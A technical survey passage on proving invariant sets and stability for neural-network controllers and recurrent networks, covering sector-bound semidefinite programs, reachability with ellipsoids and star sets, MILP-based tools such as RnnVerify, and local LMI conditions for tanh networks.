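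In one example from the discrete-time paper, the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(u), which is unstable without control, and the controller has one state. Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech measure each ellipsoid by the largest centred square that fits inside it. The older sector bound gives a half-width of 1.57. The new condition gives 1.76 without anti-windup correction and 1.92 with the best correction, so the new condition contributes at least as much to the improvement as the correction does. The loop has two further equilibria at plant states of ±5, which no certified ellipsoid around the origin can contain. The certified ellipsoid extends beyond the linear region, so the proof covers trajectories on which the actuator saturates.

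In a second example, an aircraft model with two actuators, the corresponding measure rises from 1.75 to 3.08. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) still uses the generalised condition for saturated inputs.

The condition fails for tanh because tanh has no exactly linear range. The counterpart of the dead zone, v − tanh(v), is nonzero for every v except 0, so the first case of the proof no longer gives zero. At a state with vᵢ = 0.5 and (Hx)ᵢ = −0.6, the product is zero for saturation but negative for tanh, because vᵢ − tanh(vᵢ) is 0.038 and tanh(vᵢ) + (Hx)ᵢ is −0.138.

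For tanh, the condition fails at some states whenever a row of H is not a multiple of the same row of C, so the row's direction can no longer be chosen freely. Even when the row is a multiple, the condition can fail near the edge of the region. For example, if a row of H is −0.5 times the row of C, the condition is a sector bound with lower slope 0.5, which holds up to |v| = 2 for saturation but only up to |v| = 1.915 for tanh. La Bella and colleagues later adapted the approach to sigmoid recurrent networks.

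### Neural controllers with sector bounds fixed in advance

Yin and colleagues applied local sectors to a linear plant controlled by a feedforward network. The controller has no memory, but the closed loop does because the plant carries its state from step to step. With one hidden layer and zero biases, the loop is x⁺ = Ax + BW₂φ(W₁x), which is the recurrent network equation x⁺ = Ax + Dφ(Cx) with D = BW₂ and C = W₁. Their ellipsoids therefore bound the plant's state, which corresponds to the hidden state of a recurrent network.

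The method starts with an interval of half-width δ, chosen around the equilibrium value of each first-layer pre-activation. Interval arithmetic then gives the ranges for the deeper layers. If each input j to a neuron is within rⱼ of its centre, the neuron's pre-activation is within Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ of its value at those centres. Each range determines a pair of slopes, and a semidefinite program searches for an ellipsoid that satisfies the decrease condition.

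The program needs containment inequalities only for the first layer, whose pre-activations are linear in the plant's state. Interval arithmetic then gives the intervals of the deeper layers, but these can be loose because it assumes the worst combination of inputs at every neuron. With δ = 0.1, the first-layer slopes are at least 0.997. A second-layer neuron that receives 32 such signals with weights of size 0.5 may have a pre-activation as large as 1.59, and its lower slope falls to 0.58.

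The slopes must be known before the solver starts because the sector inequality multiplies them by unknown multipliers. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values for δ and keeping the largest ellipsoid, to balance tight sectors against a large region.

Their first example is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a torque limit of 0.7 Nm. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The pendulum itself is nonlinear, so the analysis also treats θ − sin θ as an uncertain term with its own local sector, valid for angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees). The ellipsoid must stay within both this limit and the intervals for δ = 0.1. The program found such an ellipsoid, which proves that the controller returns the pendulum to the upright position from every state inside it.

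In the second example, a network of the same size steers a car travelling at 28 m/s. The plant's four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The proof also allows for an actuator error of up to 10 per cent. With δ = 0.6, Yin and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. The first used only local sectors, which let a neuron's gain change from one end of its range to the other between steps. The second added an "off-by-one" constraint, which uses the bounds on the slope of tanh to relate a neuron's outputs at two consecutive steps.

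| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P (smaller is better) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest workable δ | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume of the certified region grows only with the square root of the determinant, not in proportion to it as Yin and colleagues treat it, so the region is about 1.9 times as large. But the constraint also adds one state per neuron to the Lyapunov function. With 64 neurons, this raises the number of unknowns in P from 10 to more than 2,300.

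The car's controller was trained on roads with curvature between −1/200 and 1/200 per metre, but the certificate assumes zero curvature. The ellipsoid therefore proves only that the car recovers on a straight road. It gives no bound for a road that keeps curving, because a persistent disturbance requires an additional term in the matrix inequality, like the α-weighted term for bounded inputs.

Interval-based sectors remain in use. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) applies them to controllers for reaction-diffusion equations, and *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) applies them to systems with delays. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) extends the method to controllers that transmit a new command only when an event triggers it. *Controller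 Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) compares two pre-activations with each other, rather than one with its equilibrium value, and uses the resulting constraints to design controllers.

Another line of work replaces the sectors with exact descriptions of the activation functions. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation v, the output y is the only number satisfying y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use such polynomial relations to search for Lyapunov functions that need not be quadratic. Their semidefinite programs directly enlarge the estimate of the basin. The method also applies to recurrent controllers. Because tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, they propose substitute activation functions that behave similarly,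 but a controller already trained with tanh still needs an inexact description. They also note that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a controller with a single neuron.

### Bounding the states one step at a time

In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) ask a more limited question about similar control loops, namely where the state can be after 1, 2, …, N steps if it starts in a given set. They solve a semidefinite program to find a small ellipsoid or polytope that contains all possible next states, then repeat the process with that shape as the new starting set.

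Each run applies the S-procedure. One quadratic expression is nonnegative for every state in the starting set, a second is nonnegative for every valid combination of neuron inputs and outputs, and a third is at most zero exactly when the next state lies in the cover. The program requires the sum of the three to be at most zero. Hu and colleagues work with ReLU networks and handle actuator limits exactly by writing the clipping of the control signal as two more ReLU layers.

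In their first example, a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons moves a point along a line. They prove that every starting state with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25 leads into a small square around the origin within six steps, without violating the limits on position and velocity. The covers are polytopes with eight faces in directions chosen beforehand. Each face requires its own semidefinite program at each step, so the proof takes 48 programs.

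The second example is a six-state quadrotor whose controller has two layers of 32 neurons. Good directions for a polytope's faces are hard to find in six dimensions, so Hu and colleagues use ellipsoids, which require solving one program per step. Ten steps cover one second of flight.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) made the method more scalable by replacing the semidefinite program with a linear program. It also accounted for uncertainty in the plant and tightened the bounds by dividing the set of initial states into parts.

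*Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* (Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths, 2021) shows that a covering ellipsoid can also be used to detect faults with a single pass through a network. The network predicts the next sensor reading from the current reading and N past ones, each known up to an ellipsoid of measurement noise. The program covers all predictions consistent with these ellipsoids, and the detector raises an alarm if the next reading is too far from the cover. If each noise ellipsoid holds with probability p, the false alarm rate is at most 1 − pᴺ⁺², or about 5 per cent for p = 0.99 and N = 3. The network takes measurements as inputs rather than its own earlier predictions, partly because this keeps the input bounds the same at every step. In a recurrent network, each cover becomes the next input set, so its excess size carries over to the next step.

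### From a chain of covers to an invariant set

A chain of N covers, like an unrolled network, bounds the state only up to step N. If some cover contains the next one, the network maps that cover into itself, so the chain bounds the state at all times. The earlier covers bound the state until it reaches that cover. For two ellipsoids with the same centre, the earlier one contains the later one exactly when S for the earlier one minus S for the later one is positive semidefinite.

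An ellipsoid can shrink in volume at each step without being invariant. The linear system x₁⁺ = 0.9x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.9x₁ maps an ellipse with half-lengths 1 along x₁ and 0.1 along x₂ to a smaller one turned by 90°, which extends outside the first. The second step gives an ellipse that fits inside the first, so the union of the first two ellipses is invariant, although neither is invariant alone.

A chain may also never produce a nested pair, even when an invariant ellipsoid exists. For x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.2, the global sector maps an interval of half-width r to one of half-width 0.5r + 0.2. Starting from 0, the half-widths are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and they keep growing towards 0.4, so no interval in the chain maps into itself. Widening a late interval to half-width 0.41 makes it invariant, since the next half-width is 0.405. Starting from 1, the next half-width is 0.7, so the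 initial interval is already invariant.

The two kinds of proof can also be combined. If the last cover in a chain lies inside an invariant ellipsoid from a local certificate, the chain bounds the hidden states for the first N steps and the ellipsoid bounds them after that. Hu and colleagues did not combine the two, and left the certification of invariance to future work.

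## 2019 to 2023: invariants found by neural-network verification tools

Control engineers choose a shape and then prove that the state can't leave it. Researchers in software verification came to invariant sets because they wanted to use their existing tools for feedforward networks on recurrent ones. These tools take a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of bad outputs, and search for an allowed input that produces a bad output. The network is safe if the tool proves that no such input exists.

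The search can be exact for ReLU networks because each neuron either passes on its pre-activation or outputs zero, and both cases are linear. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program with some variables restricted to integers, uses a 0-1 variable for each neuron to represent which case applies. But these verifiers handle only networks without loops, so applying them to a recurrent network requires replacing its loop.

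### Unrolling and its cost

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) studied a ReLU recurrent network that observes an environment and acts on it. They unrolled the network, replacing its recurrent loop with copies of the network, and proved that the unrolled version gives the same output as the original for every input sequence of the chosen length. Because the action at step n depends on all observations so far, their procedure adds an unrolled network of length n for each step n. It combines these with linear constraints for the environment and passes the problem to a MILP solver. If the property being checked fails, their tool, RNSVerify, returns a sequence of states and actions that violates it.

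An unrolled network receives all its inputs at once, so it must store those for later steps until they are needed. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways to do this. The first multiplies every input by its weights at the start, so each stored input takes one number per hidden unit. The second stores the raw inputs and multiplies each by its weights only at its own step.

Akintunde and colleagues tested a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to balance a pendulum by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts up to π/64 radians to the right of vertical and may be moving further right. They asked whether it could be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps. For n = 3 and an angle of π/70, about 0.045 radians, the tool found a failure. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the network kept pushing it left until it was 0.046 radians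 past vertical.

The problem grew much faster than the number of steps, which may reach the hundreds in speech networks. Going from one step to eight raised the number of variables from 273 to 11,130 when the inputs were weighted at the start, and to 4,970 when they were carried raw. With an angle of π/10, weighting the inputs at the start took 0.06 seconds for one step and 693 seconds for eight. Carrying raw inputs cut the eight-step query to 0.7 seconds, although the seven-step query still took 32 seconds.

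### RnnVerify: one copy and a bound that moves with time

Jacoby and colleagues used a single copy of the network. In a recurrent network, a memory unit holds a hidden neuron's value from the previous step. Their "snapshot network" replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input m and adds an input t for the time step. An invariant limits the values that m can take at time t. The snapshot network has only one more neuron than the original, however long the sequence is.

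The running example is the accumulating neuron x⁺ = max(0, x + u), which starts at 0 and receives inputs between −3 and 3. At step t the memory unit m holds the result of the t − 1 earlier steps, so the proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1 because the memory starts at 0. To check the inductive step, the tool uses the verifier to search for values with |u| ≤ 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) for which the new state exceeds 3t. None exist because m + u is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.

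A separate query uses the invariant to prove the safety property that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The verifier searches for a time t from 1 to 5, an allowed u and an allowed m that give an output of at least 16. The largest possible output is 12 + 3 = 15, so again no such values exist. If the verifier does find values, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may be unable to produce that m at that time. The inductive check works for a candidate invariant from any source, including a set computed by semidefinite programming.

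RnnVerify looks for upper and lower bounds of the form α(t − 1). With one memory unit, bisection is enough to find α. For the upper bound, α has to increase if the inductive check fails, because the bound is too tight, and decrease if the check succeeds but the safety query fails.

When a layer has several memory units, the coefficients in their bounds depend on each other. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, m₁ + m₂ − u), where |u| ≤ 3 and m₁ is the neuron's previous value. If m₂ is always 0, the bound 8(t − 1) on m₁ passes the check. If m₂ can be as large as 2(t − 1), the next value can reach 10t − 7, which exceeds the permitted 8t from t = 4 on. The coefficient for m₁ must then be at least 2t + 1 for every step t that the proof covers, so a proof covering 20 steps needs a coefficient of at least 41.

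RnnVerify therefore uses a MILP to choose all the coefficients of a layer together so that the bounds are as narrow as possible. The program includes a separate constraint for every step up to the last one, because αt is linear in α only when t is fixed. This brings back some dependence on sequence length, but each program covers one layer instead of the whole network, and solving it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If the resulting invariant is too weak for the safety query, the tool requires tighter coefficients and solves the program again.

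Another example in the paper has a bound that is correct but fails the inductive check. A second neuron sums the accumulating neuron's values over five steps. Jacoby and colleagues bound the second neuron's memory by 9(t − 1), which can be shown to be correct by summing the first neuron's bounds. But at t = 4 the two invariants allow a memory of 27 and a new contribution of 12. Their sum, 39, is more than the 36 allowed at the next step, so the bound isn't inductive and a larger coefficient is needed.

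### What RnnVerify proved

The main test used six networks trained to recognise speakers, each with about 220 neurons, most of them in five layers without memory. The recurrent part had one or two layers of two, four or eight memory units each, so the hidden state had between two and eight dimensions.

For each network, Jacoby and colleagues took 25 random inputs, held each one constant over time, and let every entry vary by up to 0.01 at every step. They used RnnVerify to check that the second most likely speaker could not overtake the most likely one at the final step. With sequence lengths from 2 to 20, this gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67 per cent, and left the rest undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. Checking inductive steps took 85 per cent of the running time.

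The comparison with RNSVerify, an unrolling tool, needed a smaller network that RNSVerify could handle. On a query with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

Queries about longer sequences were harder to prove and often took much longer. For the network with four memory units in a single recurrent layer, the average time rose from 0.56 seconds at two steps to 264 seconds at 20. RnnVerify proved every query for both networks with two memory units per layer. For the network with eight memory units in one layer, it proved all 25 queries at two steps, five at three steps, and two at each longer length. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep widening with each step, while the actual values usually don't increase much.

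For example, the neuron x⁺ = max(0, 0.5x + u) starts at 0 and stays in the invariant interval [0, 6] for inputs between −3 and 3. The tightest bound of RnnVerify's form is again 3(t − 1), since the state can be 3 after one step. This bound is 57 at t = 20 and 537 at t = 180. The fixed interval [0, 6] is tighter from t = 4 on, and one inductive check without the variable t proves that it holds for all time.

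The template α(t − 1) can't express this interval because it forces the bound to be 0 at t = 1. But m ≤ 6 is also a linear constraint, so the same verifier could check it. A growing bound is still necessary for networks without a bounded invariant set, such as the accumulating neuron.

### Polytopes for networks that make decisions

Also in 2020, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, looked for fixed sets. Their networks model an experiment in which a person or animal watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. Each network has a seven-dimensional hidden state and runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. It receives a noisy signal for the motion and a second signal that marks the response period. A choice counts only if the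 output stays above 0.5 or below −0.5, whichever is correct, throughout the last ten steps.

They checked whether the network chooses correctly whenever every motion sample points the same way with at least a given strength, and whether a single strong sample in the opposite direction can reverse the choice. The second check bears on the neuroscience question of whether subjects add up evidence over time or respond to momentary spikes.

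A ReLU layer maps a polytope to a union of polytopes. Zhang and colleagues cut the starting polytope into pieces on which each neuron is either always on or always off, then apply the corresponding linear map to the corners of each piece. In their two-neuron example, one polytope becomes three after a single step. Repeating this gives the exact reachable set, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

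Invariants can stop this growth. The limits on the inputs are constant within the motion period and within the response period, so the method searches for a separate invariant polytope in each. The search starts with a polytope P and computes its image after one step. If the image lies inside P, then P is invariant. Otherwise, the search enlarges P to include the image and checks again, until P is invariant or extends into the unsafe region. If P reaches the unsafe region, the search restarts from the exact image one step later. This is abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces exact sets of states with larger, simpler ones and repeats a step until no new states appear. Unlike Barabanov and Prokhorov's iteration, which shrinks a large invariant set, this one enlarges a small set until it becomes invariant.

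Enlarging the set to the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both polytopes, gives a tight result but takes a lot of computation, and the process may never finish. For x⁺ = max(0, 0.5x + u) and the starting set {0}, the upper ends of the successive sets are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, always below 6. Standard "widening" operators drop faces to guarantee that the process ends, but the result may be too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues keep the directions of the existing faces, move each face outwards just far enough to include the image, and intersect the result with the smallest box around both sets. This limits the number of faces but doesn't guarantee that the process will end.

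An invariant polytope for the motion period bounds the hidden state no matter how long the dots move. Zhang and colleagues decide whether the polytope is safe by propagating cruder interval bounds through the response period.

The first property was tested on 30 ranges of motion strength, with a limit of 100 minutes each. The method with invariants settled 27 ranges, propagating polytopes without invariants settled 23, and the exact method of NNV, a verification toolbox, settled 19. Interval bounds were enough for 19 of the ranges. The gain from invariants came on eight harder ranges with positive motion signals. The method with invariants settled all eight, while propagation alone settled four and exact NNV settled none.

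On the other three ranges, which had negative signals, every version of the paper's method failed, while NNV took half a second. Within 15 steps, the polytopes had about 100,000 faces in only seven dimensions, and the method has to convert repeatedly between faces and corners. For the second property, the method with invariants settled 23 of 48 ranges, and exact NNV settled 29. Here both the number of polytopes and the number of their faces grew quickly.

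### Star sets

NNV avoids these conversions by representing polytopes as star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear inequalities on coefficients a₁, …, aₘ. It contains every point c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. A linear map changes the centre and the vectors but does not change the inequalities, so NNV does not have to compute the new faces or corners.

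*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to recurrent networks. At each step, the pre-activation is the sum of a term from the old hidden state and a term from the new input. The input can take any allowed value regardless of the old state, so the set of possible pre-activations is the Minkowski sum of the two terms' sets, which contains every sum of one point from each. For star sets, this sum is computed by adding the centres, joining the two lists of vectors and keeping all the inequalities. In the example x⁺ = max(0, 0.5x + u), the states [0, 3] contribute [0, 1.5] and the inputs contribute [−3, 3]. Their sum is [−3, 4.5], which the ReLU maps to the new set of states, [0, 4.5].

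The computation carries a set from step to step without unrolling the network. The set's description still grows because each step adds coefficients for new inputs. With 40 inputs per step, there are 800 input coefficients after 20 steps.

In the exact version, a star also splits in two whenever a neuron's pre-activation can be either positive or negative. With n neurons, this produces up to 2ⁿᵀ sets of hidden states after T steps. One input in the experiments led to 3 output stars after 5 steps and 4,181 after 20, and the computation time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The approximate version avoids splitting by enclosing the bent graph of the ReLU in a triangle. This adds one coefficient and three inequalities per neuron and keeps a single star, which may include states the network can't reach. Another setting saves time by using rough ranges for some or all neurons instead of solving linear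 programs.

Tran and colleagues call the resulting set an invariant, by which they mean a collection of constraints that links the current state to earlier states and inputs over a finite number of steps, rather than a set that the state can't leave. The method doesn't show that the state stays inside at the next step, so the proof ends at the last step computed. It would extend to unlimited time if one of the sets contained its successor, as with the ellipsoidal covers of Hu and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues point out that checking whether one star contains another requires a conversion to faces and corners that star sets otherwise avoid.

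The comparison with RnnVerify used the same six speaker networks and 25 inputs. The table gives the number of inputs for which each tool reported a proof and the average time at 20 steps. The star results are from the most precise approximate star method.

| Memory units in the recurrent layers | RnnVerify, 5 steps | Stars, 5 steps | RnnVerify, 20 steps | Stars, 20 steps | RnnVerify, seconds | Stars, seconds |
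|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 9 | 8.3 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 25 | 150.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 and 2 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 18 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 21 | 2.6 | 509.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 17 | 14.4 | 10.6 |

Star sets did much better on most of the larger networks, where RnnVerify's growing bounds were too loose. For the four largest, Tran and colleagues' detailed results add up to 1,666 proofs out of 1,900 queries for star sets and 968 for RnnVerify. Their text gives RnnVerify's total as 1,241, but the original RnnVerify results also add up to far fewer, at 969. Star sets were over a thousand times as fast as RnnVerify on the network with four memory units, but about 200 times slower on the one with two layers of four.

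The two tools also gave conflicting results on the small network from the comparison with unrolling. RnnVerify had reported all 25 inputs robust at every length from 2 to 20, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. This may be partly because RnnVerify's queries compare only the two most likely speakers, whereas Tran and colleagues count a change to any other speaker as a failure. RNSVerify, which is exact, had matched RnnVerify's results on the narrower question. But when Tran and colleagues raised the allowed change in the inputs from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 robust, which suggests a fault in the software. Until someone finds the cause, RnnVerify's count of 1,919 proofs is less certain than the reasoning behind its method.

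### Tools for unlimited time

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, returned to agents acting in an environment and gave an algorithm for verifying properties that must always hold. To prove that the environment stays in a set C, the algorithm first bounds every action the network could take after any sequence of observations from C. A MILP solver then checks whether the environment, starting anywhere in C and receiving any of these actions, remains in C. If it does, C is invariant, so an environment that starts in C never leaves it.

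This check combines every state with every possible action, including combinations that never occur. A controller that keeps a cart on a track by pushing it away from the nearer end would fail the check, because it also covers pushes towards that end.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, track the environment's state and the hidden state together. They search for an invariant in two ways. The first starts from the initial states and adds the states reached at each step until a step adds nothing new. The second starts from all possible states and applies the dynamics repeatedly until the property holds everywhere in the remaining set, and it also checks the states reached in the first few steps. They prove the general problem undecidable, so the search may end without an answer.

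Even a very simple invariant can be invisible to a method that bounds each neuron separately. In an example by Hosseini and colleagues, a memory neuron adds y₁ − y₂ to its previous value at each step and applies a ReLU, where

y₁ = max(0, u₂ − u₁),  y₂ = max(0, u₁ + u₂),

and both inputs are between 0 and 1. Interval bounds allow the memory to reach 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps. But y₁ never exceeds y₂, so a memory that starts at 0 stays there. An exact MILP keeps the connection between y₁ and y₂ and finds this.

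Much of the work on recurrent networks, including *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), still fixes the number of steps in advance. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the errors that build up over a sequence by splitting a neuron's range at zero, so that a ReLU can be represented exactly on each half. They split early neurons first, since an error there affects every later step. Each split can double the number of cases, so they split only the neurons that most affect the result.

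## 2024 and 2025: local ellipsoids computed for recurrent networks

Semidefinite programs avoid the case splits of ReLU verifiers, but the local version for saturated actuators requires a range where the function is exactly linear, and tanh has no such range. La Bella and colleagues adapted this local version to recurrent networks with tanh and similar activation functions in a 2025 *Automatica* paper. They derived two alternative sets of LMIs, and a solution to either set gives an invariant ellipsoid inside the origin's basin of attraction.

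### The shortfall of the activation function

Without inputs, the network is x⁺ = Ax + Dφ(v) with v = Cx. La Bella and colleagues replace φ with q(v) = v − φ(v), the amount by which the activation function falls short of the identity. The network becomes

x⁺ = Āx − Dq(v),  with Ā = A + DC.

For tanh, the shortfall is 0.0003 at v = 0.1, 0.24 at v = 1 and 2.0 at v = 3. The behaviour of small states therefore depends mainly on the matrix Ā, the network's linearisation at the origin, and q matters only as the states grow.

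The global sector bound says that φ(v) and q(v) never have opposite signs. Combining it with the requirement that V(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x decrease gives the baseline test, which is that the matrix

```
(  S      −SCᵀ     SĀᵀ  )
( −CS      2U     −UDᵀ  )
(  ĀS     −DU       S   )
```

be positive definite for some positive definite S and some diagonal U. La Bella and colleagues take this test from Massimetti, Zaccarian and colleagues (2009), in *Linear discrete-time global and regional anti-windup*, who studied saturated actuators. It carries over to tanh because the proof uses only the sector bound. If the test succeeds, every trajectory converges to the origin at an exponential rate.

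### Why an integrator defeats the global test

A positive definite matrix stays positive definite if we delete a row and the matching column. Deleting the middle block row and column above leaves a condition on S and Ā alone. By the Schur complement, this condition means that V decreases along the linear system x⁺ = Āx.

Adding D times the middle block row to the last one, then doing the same with the columns, gives a second requirement. The matrix stays positive definite, while Ā becomes A and −DU becomes DU. Deleting the middle blocks now shows that V also decreases along x⁺ = Ax. So the linear systems at the two edges of the sector, given by A and Ā, must share a quadratic Lyapunov function, a requirement that loops with an integrator do not meet.

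An integrator adds up the tracking error, z⁺ = z + r − y, where r is the reference and y is the plant's output. If every state of the plant model passes through tanh, setting φ = 0 makes the output zero, and with r = 0 the integrator's value stays constant. The matrix A therefore has an eigenvalue of 1, and the test fails. Changing the controller's gains doesn't help, because the controller's signal reaches the plant only through neurons whose outputs are zero when φ = 0.

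The test can succeed in a loop with integral action, although La Bella and colleagues write that it never can. D'Amico and colleagues give a plant model with one tanh state and one linear state, for which a solver found a controller with an integrator that passes their global test. Any loop that passes that test also satisfies the matrix inequality above. When they changed the linear state to a tanh state, the solver found no solution.

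For a plant with bounded output, the global test would fail even with a better description of tanh, so a quadratic certificate for the loop has to be local. D'Amico and colleagues point out that a constant reference above the largest possible output makes the integrator's state grow without limit. If the output never exceeds 1 and the reference is 1.1, the state rises by at least 0.1 per step. Even with a zero reference, recovery from large states is too slow for a global quadratic certificate, which would require the state to shrink by at least a fixed percentage per step, on average. The accumulator x⁺ = x − 0.5 tanh(x) from earlier sections moves by at most 0.5 per step, so it takes about 2,000 steps to return from 1,000.

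### Splitting tanh into saturation and a remainder

One of the two local conditions writes tanh as

φ(v) = sat(v) − ψ(v),

where sat clips v to the interval from −1 to 1 and ψ is the remainder. The ratio ψ(v)/v is never negative, and it is largest at v = 1, where it equals 1 − tanh(1), or about 0.2384. Call this number θ. For the activation function v/(1 + |v|), La Bella and colleagues use θ = 0.52. The exact value is 0.5, so their bound is valid but slightly loose.

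The shortfall now has two parts, q(v) = dz(v) + ψ(v), where dz(v) = v − sat(v) is the dead zone. The generalised sector condition of Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech applies to the dead zone. Although no neuron in the network actually saturates at 1, the condition is a fact about the number v, so the proof can use it anyway. The two inequalities are

dz(v)ᵀW(sat(v) + Hx) ≥ 0 whenever ‖Hx‖∞ ≤ 1,

ψ(v)ᵀY(θv − ψ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v,

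where W and Y are diagonal matrices of positive multipliers and H is a free matrix.

By the S-procedure, it is enough that

V(x) − V(x⁺) − 2dzᵀW(Cx − dz + Hx) − 2ψᵀY(θCx − ψ) > 0

for all vectors x, dz and ψ that are not all zero, with dz and ψ now treated as free variables. The next state is x⁺ = Āx − D(dz + ψ). Taking the Schur complement and substituting U = W⁻¹, R = Y⁻¹ and L = HS turns the inequality into the requirement that the matrix

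```
(   S        −(CS + L)ᵀ    −θSCᵀ     SĀᵀ  )
( −(CS + L)      2U           0      −UDᵀ  )
(  −θCS           0          2R      −RDᵀ  )
(   ĀS          −DU         −DR        S   )
```

be positive definite. The rows of L must also satisfy the same containment LMIs as for saturation, which keep E(S) inside the region where ‖Hx‖∞ ≤ 1. Both sector inequalities then hold throughout E(S), and invariance follows by the usual induction.

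All unknowns appear linearly, so a single semidefinite program finds the certificate. To enlarge the ellipsoid, La Bella and colleagues maximise γ subject to S ⪰ γI, which gives the ellipsoid that contains the largest ball around the origin. Maximising log det S instead gives the ellipsoid with the largest volume. Both objectives aim to cover as many safe starting points as possible, whereas bounding reachable states calls for a small ellipsoid. Since V decreases throughout E(S), every smaller ellipsoid with the same centre and shape is also invariant, so a trajectory that starts close to the origin has a tighter bound.

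### Narrowing the sector

The other local condition keeps tanh whole and raises the lower line of its sector. For each neuron, a number h > 0 sets how far. La Bella and colleagues prove that

q(v)·(φ(v) − hq(v)) ≥ 0 whenever |v| ≤ ȳ(h),

where the limit ȳ(h) falls as h rises. The inequality is the same as φ(v)/v ≥ h/(1 + h), so h fixes the slope of the lower line and ȳ(h) is the point where the graph of φ crosses that line. There is no formula for ȳ(h), but one can compute it numerically. For tanh it takes the following values.

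| h | Slope of the lower line | Largest pre-activation ȳ(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 2.985 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.915 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.288 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.553 |

The resulting matrix inequality differs from the global one in a single block. With h now standing for the diagonal matrix of the neurons' values, the matrix

```
(  S        −SCᵀ       SĀᵀ  )
( −CS     2(I + h)U   −UDᵀ  )
(  ĀS       −DU         S   )
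```

must be positive definite. For every neuron i, the matrix

```
(  S      SCᵢᵀ    )
( CᵢS    ȳ(hᵢ)²   )
```

must be positive semidefinite. The second matrix keeps every pre-activation in E(S) within its limit, and the same induction completes the proof.

The product of h and U is not linear when both are unknown, so La Bella and colleagues search over h. They first find the smallest workable value. Treating the product hU as one unknown makes this a semidefinite program, because ȳ(h) doesn't appear in the first matrix. They then raise h in small steps, with the same value for all neurons, solve a semidefinite program for the largest ellipsoid at each step, and keep the best. Raising h gives more freedom in the shape of the ellipsoid but restricts the pre-activations to a smaller range. The paper prints the objective of the initial program with the wrong sign, so the program as printed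 would maximize h instead of minimizing it.

For a one-layer network with its equilibrium at the origin, this is the local sector of Yin and colleagues, with a search over h instead of their grid of half-widths. La Bella and colleagues add a calculated starting point, a proof of when the search succeeds, and a way to choose the controller at the same time.

Each condition relies on a scalar inequality that must hold for infinitely many values of v, and a numerical search could miss a violation between two sample points. La Bella and colleagues therefore checked the inequalities with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Their published Coq code covers θ for the two activation functions above and the narrowed sector for h = 0.5, 1 and 2. It doesn't cover the matrix inequalities, which an ordinary solver handles in floating-point arithmetic.

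### Which networks have a local certificate

The narrowed-sector condition has a solution for some h exactly when Ā is stable. La Bella and colleagues prove necessity by deleting the middle blocks, as before. For sufficiency, they start with an S for which V decreases along x⁺ = Āx and choose any U. The blocks outside the middle of the matrix don't contain h, so a large enough h makes the matrix positive definite. This h also fixes the limits ȳ(h), which may be very small. Multiplying S and U by the same small number preserves the first inequality and shrinks the ellipsoid until it fits within these limits.

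A does not have to be stable, so the integrator is no longer an obstacle. But the proof shows only that some ellipsoid exists, and it may be tiny.

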